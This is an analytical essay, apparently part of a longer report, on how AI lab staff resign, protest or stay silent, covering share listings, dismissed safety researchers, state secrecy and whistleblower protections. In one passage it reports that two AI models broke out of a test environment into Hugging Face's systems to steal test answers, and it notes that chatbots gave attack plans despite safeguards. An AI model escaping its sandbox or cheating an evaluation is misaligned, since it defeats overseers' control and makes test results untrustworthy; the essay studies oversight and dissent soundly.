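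Two departures in one week of February 2026 drew wide attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril." He did not name a decision he objected to, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values there. He planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a *New York Times* essay objecting to the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that OpenAI said it would label the ads and that they would not influence answers. Hitzig feared that ad revenue would give OpenAI strong reasons to break its own rules.

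OpenAI could learn far more from Hitzig's essay than Anthropic could from Sharma's letter. Hitzig's objection also differs from the others because people can avoid a chatbot's advertisements more easily than they could avoid a runaway AI system.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 reached many more people. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but were racing to be first because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

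Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He could have waited to say the same things, so his timing suggests that he felt strongly, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later. This objection explains why he didn't join another developer.

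In October David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic* that its culture was broken. He said he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied major launches. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, he wanted AI companies to plan as carefully as nuclear power plants do. He wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes, but said he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider changes. Workload also helps explain why scientists at Los Alamos protested less than those in Chicago in 1945. Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside.

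OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He said it was also strengthening its monitoring and the security of its test environments.

These cases fit the third prediction, but they almost had to, because people who leave over a catastrophe they fear and say nothing don't appear in the news as protesters. Calcalist's August 2026 list of departures included Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. An outsider who knows only that they left can't tell whether they feared a catastrophe, were exhausted or had a better offer.

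A fairer test would follow everybody in a group, whether or not they spoke. The closest evidence is from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune (2024) in August 2024 that he estimated resignations had cut OpenAI's staff working on the long-term dangers of AI from about 30 to about 16. Although this was the team most concerned with a public evil, only a few of those who left, such as Leike and Kokotajlo himself, had criticized the company loudly. The others may have had nothing to protest about, or the non-disparagement terms may have kept them quiet.

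### What Anthropic's share listing changes

Anthropic sold its shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). They fell below that price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

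The rise makes leaving more expensive for someone whose shares have not vested. An employee with 10,000 unvested shares would have given up $830,000 at the offer price and about $1.2 million on December 4. She could have estimated the loss before the listing, but now she can look up the share price every day.

Vested shares, by contrast, make it easier to leave. An employee keeps them whether she stays or goes, and the listing lets her sell them. Companies that list usually stop employees from selling for the first few months. Once that period ends, someone who has sold several million dollars of shares can live without the salary and risk offending future employers. The listing should therefore give recent recruits a reason to stay and make it easier for early employees to leave. If money has been keeping objectors at Anthropic, some long-serving staff should leave when they can sell. By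 early December it was too soon to check for such departures.

The listing may also discourage voice. A researcher who publicly warns that her company is dangerous could now visibly lower the value of her colleagues' savings. Coxon made a point of telling Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, which a critic who stays, or who leaves with vested shares, can't say.

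### Speaking up without leaving

The largest act of voice by AI staff was "Pacing the Frontier," a statement that employees of the leading developers published on July 28, 2026. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. OpenAI had disclosed that month that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to steal the answers to the test. The statement had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324, including 394 people at OpenAI.

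The signers took little risk. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement contained no request to any one company. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause yet. In contrast, Leo Szilard's 1945 petition challenged what its signers' own government was about to do, and General Groves tried to build a case against him. "Pacing the Frontier" shows that many AI staff will speak when their leaders agree with them, but it can't show how many would sign something their leaders opposed.

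Two Anthropic employees went further when Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, and said he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

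Few weapons designers said anything comparable in public while keeping their jobs. Hirschman's account of loyalty fits Hubinger and Marks well, since both seem attached to Anthropic's purpose and both used voice instead of leaving. But Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. If so, he and Hubinger were publicly saying what their superiors already thought, and speaking out would have been fairly safe.

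James Thomson's account of how officials domesticated critics of the Vietnam War suggests that a developer that lets its staff say openly that its product could kill everyone can look unusually honest while it carries on building. That doesn't make Hubinger or Marks insincere, and their statements gave the public information that Thomson's colleagues had kept inside the government. To judge whether their voice had any effect, we would need to know whether Anthropic changed a decision because of it.

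According to Nolan, both companies responded to the summer's incidents by taking steps to pause some training while they investigated. Both were reportedly also working on more powerful models, and OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training one on August 28. Executives at both companies argued that safety and capability need not conflict, because more capable models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time.

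Some staff at Google DeepMind are also trying to unionize, which Tech Policy Press describes as an attempt to gain more control over the technology. In Gehlbach's model of exit and voice, a union would make it easier for employees to organize and let them act together without their leaders' approval.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the danger of humans losing control of AI and examined OpenAI's internal records of the incident. Wang had coined the term "pacing." All three had posted in September about safety or about slowing down.

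OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct by the three fired employees. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that OpenAI said each of them had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo by a research leader praised the three and said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

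The researchers answered in an open letter on October 8. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press and said they had stayed within the duties of their jobs. They gave separate accounts of what had happened to each of them:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A guard took his badge and walked him out.
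- Balesni said managers told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working with other companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by humans, and said that board members and executives knew about it.
- Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, she said, and had not removed it when she asked. She reported opening a sensitive message within minutes.

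Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) points out that nobody outside the dispute has tested either account. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three are accused of mishandling. It may have good reasons, including the privacy of the people concerned and the need to protect the secrets themselves, but outsiders cannot judge the dispute without that information. A company may dismiss a critic for breaking a rule, but it may also look harder for broken rules among its critics. James Doyle's dismissal from Los Alamos in 2014 left the same uncertainty.

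OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in January, when it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about protecting children. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections.

The suspicion may affect colleagues as much as the truth. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next." The three have an obvious interest in saying so, though frightened colleagues might well confide in them. The memo is slightly better evidence of fear, because managers had little need to assure employees that they would not lose their jobs for raising concerns unless some were worried that they would.

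There is no direct evidence that the dismissals silenced anyone. Robinson published his criticism of OpenAI within days of the first report, but he had already resigned, so his case is not evidence about people who still work there. A drop in the number of OpenAI employees who sign the next petition, or who criticize the company under their own names, would be more informative, although fewer employees might sign because the petition asks for something more controversial.

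One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, did not come true. In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four outside organizations working inside the company. OpenAI kept the right to remove confidential information from their reports and to ask for delays.

### How many objectors stayed silent?

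News coverage can make protest among AI researchers look more common than it is, because newspapers report the researcher who resigns with a warning, not the thousands who go to work as usual. CNN (2026), for example, described a wave of staff "loudly ringing the alarm bell" as they left. Even the 394 signers at OpenAI would be only about 8 percent of a staff of 5,000, and many of those who didn't sign may never have seen the statement or may have disagreed with it.

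Retention figures show how many people leave but not why. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic still employed 80 percent of its recruits two years after hiring them, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. If those figures are right, about a third of OpenAI's recruits left within two years, and very few of those who left protested. Anthropic may have kept more of its recruits because they had fewer objections, more valuable shares or a stronger belief in the company's purpose.

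*People, Power and Technology*, a small British survey from 2019 by Miller and Coldicutt that Belfield cites, is one of the few sources that count workers who had misgivings, including those who never protested publicly. In it, 16 percent of AI workers said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. Since 59 percent of the AI workers said they had seen such products or decisions, about three quarters of those with misgivings had stayed. Some of them must have complained, so the share who complied quietly was smaller. The survey also predates the current race and covered few people at frontier developers.

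Many of those who stay at frontier developers and say nothing may agree with their employer's strategy rather than be suppressing an objection. Marks explained that companies keep building despite the danger because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon described much the same belief among his former colleagues at Anthropic. Someone with this belief can think that AI might kill everyone and still support her employer's strategy, because she expects a worse company to take its place if it stopped.

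Hans Bethe gave a similar reason for joining the hydrogen bomb program. Each company can cite the others, and its employees are no better placed to check the belief than scientists in a weapons laboratory were. Anyone with unvested shares also has a financial reason to hold it. Researchers could anonymously survey employees on whether they would support their company's strategy if they had no shares in it, but the answers would be hard to trust. The first months in which Anthropic's longest-serving staff can sell their shares will provide a better test, because some of them will then be able to leave without giving up much money.

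## What would state secrecy change at AI developers, and what could protect dissent?

In early December 2026, most people who trained frontier AI models still needed no security clearance. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, was considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies. It might also demand to see any significant code-breaking result first, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them.

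Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that all three had. He reports that the companies had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that some officials feared China would steal it. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months, so the companies were able to keep a large secret without a general clearance rule.

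The government also tests models partly in secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers are then asked to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before its first release to selected partners. An engineer without a clearance may therefore be unable to learn which threshold her own model crossed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published a voluntary testing framework it had finalized in August. VandeHei says that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

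None of this amounts to a state-run project. When the White House announced an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A White House task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until around mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

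### Classifying one task or taking over the industry

If the NSA's rules covered only cryptography, a researcher who disliked them could move to other work at the same company or a rival. She would still be better off leaving than accepting the rules, while objecting would become harder. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a person in that position leaves without objecting.

A state monopoly would also remove the rivals. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the American government might run a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. She suggests the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model,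 though she notes that this use is contested. A researcher with $3 million of unvested shares could then no longer replace them with a rival's $4 million offer. Her exit payoff would turn negative and, in the game, she would quietly comply.

That prediction is an inference from the model. The nearest precedent is nuclear warhead design, where much of the silence was probably due to the kind of people who joined. A state AI project would inherit staff more willing to speak out, since more than a thousand AI employees have already signed a public statement about slowing the technology down. Until AI took over more of the research, the project would also need these people enough that a joint threat to stop work might succeed.

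The effect of criminal penalties has firmer precedent. An employee who tells a reporter her company's secrets now mainly risks her job and a lawsuit. If the secrets were classified, she could go to prison under the Espionage Act. OpenAI backed down in its dispute with Daniel Kokotajlo after its contract terms became public, but disclosing a classified order would be a crime.

The government has also imposed secrecy on private cryptographers before. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received an order forbidding him to discuss it. Officials withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested. One of Reuters's sources said that some foreign cryptographers at AI companies could now have their own work classified and lose access to it. They might have to leave even if they had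 no objections. The remaining staff would have fewer ties to other countries, which might make them more receptive to appeals to national rivalry, though this is only a guess.

Dean Acheson used such an appeal in 1950 to keep Oppenheimer and James Conant quiet about the hydrogen bomb. AI staff already hear similar arguments. One of Reuters's sources complained that the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. A researcher who wanted the pause to continue would have to answer that complaint. But critics of secrecy can appeal to rivalry too. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If missile defense is a guide, such practical criticism would survive classification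 better than the objection that nobody should build the system.

Compartmentalization would make joint protest harder. "Pacing the Frontier" collected signatures from people at competing companies who could discuss it freely. In 1945 the Army stopped scientists at Oak Ridge from circulating Leo Szilard's petition, and a classified AI project could block a petition in the same way.

### Official channels for dissent

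Some agencies give staff a formal way to disagree. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, when the Vietnam War had divided American diplomats. Employees send messages to the policy planning office, which must reply, and the rules forbid reprisals. Hastings-Woodhouse calls a channel like this a reporting mechanism, because it informs leaders of a disagreement but does little to oblige them to act.

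Diplomats have used the channel to protest in large groups as well as individually. In 2016, 51 of them signed a message asking for military strikes against the Syrian government. About 1,000 signed one in January 2017 against President Trump's ban on travelers from several mainly Muslim countries. Sean Spicer, the president's spokesman, said they should "either get with the program or they can go." The ban stayed in force until courts blocked it. The signers had used an approved procedure that promised them protection, but an employee who heard Spicer could reasonably have doubted that promise.

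The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, has a process for settling disagreements. An employee with a "differing professional opinion" submits it to a panel of three people, who should have relevant expertise and, ideally, work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the decision. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel and the official who heard his appeal both rejected his argument, but Peck got a reasoned answer on the record, which Roger Boisjoly did not get the night before Challenger's launch.

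The Energy Department has a similar process for technical disputes about safety, health and the environment. Its contractors' employees can use it, including staff at the nuclear weapons laboratories, which contractors run. A Los Alamos chemist could use it to report an unsafe workshop, but not to argue that a new warhead was a mistake.

Such processes depend on how the employer behaves outside them. In *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that in 20 years the Energy Department had issued contractors only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation. GAO also found that the department had used flawed and inconsistent methods to judge whether contractor staff felt free to raise concerns. Sandra Black, who ran the employee concerns program at a contractor on the Savannah River nuclear site, said the company dismissed her for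 cooperating with GAO's auditors. The company disputed this.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a state AGI project copy the NRC's process and let a surrogate present the case so that the dissenter can stay anonymous. She notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels, and that courts have not tested whether American whistleblower laws protect people who use them.

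Her proposal goes beyond a complaint procedure and would let any technical employee stop a training run that seemed to pose an extreme and imminent risk. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota gives its production workers a similar power to stop the line. A saboteur could abuse this right, so she also considers letting staff only request a pause, though that might be too slow in an emergency. Before each major stage, the technical team would also have to convince a board that going ahead was safe, so critics, unlike Thiokol's engineers, would not have to prove that it was dangerous.

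A right to pause the work would, for at least a few hours, give even people with nowhere else to go some power over leaders who could otherwise ignore them.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what happens to people who report wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, with intelligence the most common at 20 percent. They recorded 58 items of information about each case from interviews and press reports, and gave a range where some cases were unclear.

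| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The employer or others retaliated | 57–67% |
| The whistleblower lost a job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Whistleblowing harmed the person's career | 43–57% |
| It had little or no effect on the career | 23–40% |
| It helped the career | 17–30% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83 percent made their last report to outsiders, as we would expect if internal voice often fails. Concern about losing standing with others had discouraged at least 47 percent of them, slightly more than the 43 percent known to have feared retaliation. A law against dismissal does not address that concern, because colleagues can still stop talking to a critic, as Boisjoly's did.

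Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost it after leaking classified documents. Two cases are weak evidence, but anonymity is likely to be weaker in a compartmentalized project, where only a few people know any given secret and investigators can question them all.

The sample can't show how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. It contains only people who succeeded in reporting something and became well known, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that anonymous whistleblowers are probably underrepresented among famous cases. It also leaves out people who kept quiet, so the study can't measure how many objectors stay silent out of fear. And because the sample is small, even if the 30 were typical of all whistleblowers, 17 known cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent.

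Beri and Baker recommend an AI whistleblower office that pays rewards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. At those rates, a researcher who lost $3 million of unvested shares would break even only if the penalty reached $10 million to $30 million. Rewards also require somebody to have broken a law, so they would not help a researcher who thinks a legal project endangers everyone.

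### Who the law covers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, recommended clear protections for whistleblowers. California enacted some that September in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

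The special whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They leave out contractors and most of the engineers who train the models. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, but much of what worries AI staff is legal.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. Even if Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, the law would not have protected those conversations.

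SB 53 would do still less in a state project, because it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover employees and contractors nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Congress had not passed it when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch assessed it in 2026. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Existing law for federal contractors uses similar wording, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this standard may be hard to meet when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

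Federal employees outside the intelligence agencies can generally take unclassified evidence of wrongdoing to a newspaper and keep their legal protection, but they must take classified evidence to an authorized recipient, such as their agency's inspector general. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to Congress's intelligence committees, usually through an inspector general. The law's definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy, which would rule out many objections to building a dangerous AI system.

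Agencies may not revoke a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure. But someone who believes this has happened must complain to an inspector general, and can appeal to a panel of inspectors general but not a court. The president can dismiss most of these officials, and Trump removed about 17 in January 2025. The general law protecting contractors' employees also excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities. If the NSA ran an AI project, its contractors' employees would therefore have weaker protection than those of the Energy Department's contractors.

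### Evaluators inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's embedded evaluators come from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

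Outsiders like these could raise some concerns that staff can't. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check such a claim and publish the finding without naming the employee, who wouldn't need to find colleagues to sign with her or a reporter she trusts.

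Homewood and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves when reviewers are present. Whatever the real reason for Korbak's dismissal, his former colleagues at OpenAI may now hesitate to speak frankly to an evaluator. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers to demand answers, METR depends on the companies' agreement, so it can't compel testimony or protect a source's job.

Security measures could also expose employees who talk to evaluators. Homewood and colleagues recommend recording which files reviewers open, restricting access and escorting visitors. These precautions are reasonable, since one study they cite found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But if an evaluator asks for an obscure file the day after meeting an engineer, the record of her request could help managers guess who told her about it. The company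 could reduce this risk by letting somebody outside management keep the record.

### Which protections can coexist with secrecy?

Some of this work needs protection from theft. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence jobs in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies may need government help to keep a determined state from stealing their models.

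Misuse is a weaker argument for broad secrecy. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, November 2026) reported that investigators obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their safeguards. The investigators used products that companies sell to the public, so classifying research would not have stopped them. The finding does justify withholding the exact prompts that worked.

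The same distinction helps with cryptography. Publishing a method for breaking a common code could let criminals use it before anyone had replaced the code, while announcing that a weakness exists gives everyone a reason to upgrade. OpenAI and Anthropic made such an announcement on December 5, saying that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and that newer standards were unaffected. Google and Mozilla had already sped up their upgrades after the NSA's warning three days earlier. A secrecy rule that covered methods but left staff free to say that a danger existed would preserve much of their voice.

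The main protections lower different costs, and some would survive classification better than others.

| Protection | What it changes | Would it work in a classified project? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation | Lowers the cost of voice | Partly, but courts can't review the loss of a clearance |
| Anonymous reporting | Makes punishment less likely | Poorly, if few people know the secret |
| Financial reward | Makes up for lost income | Poorly, because the government would rarely fine its own project |
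| Panel for differing opinions | Makes a complaint harder to ignore | Yes, with cleared members from outside the project |
| Right to pause work | Gives staff temporary control | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Lets staff raise a concern without organizing or going public | Yes, if project leaders can't revoke their clearances |
| Disclosure to the press | Brings in outside pressure | No, except for unclassified warnings |

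Almost nothing in the table makes leaving easier. If a government monopolized the computing power, a researcher would have no rival employer to join, but the government could let her transfer to unclassified work at the same pay and keep her clearance. In the formal game, that option would make her threat to leave the secret work credible again, though the threat would help her only as long as the project needed her.
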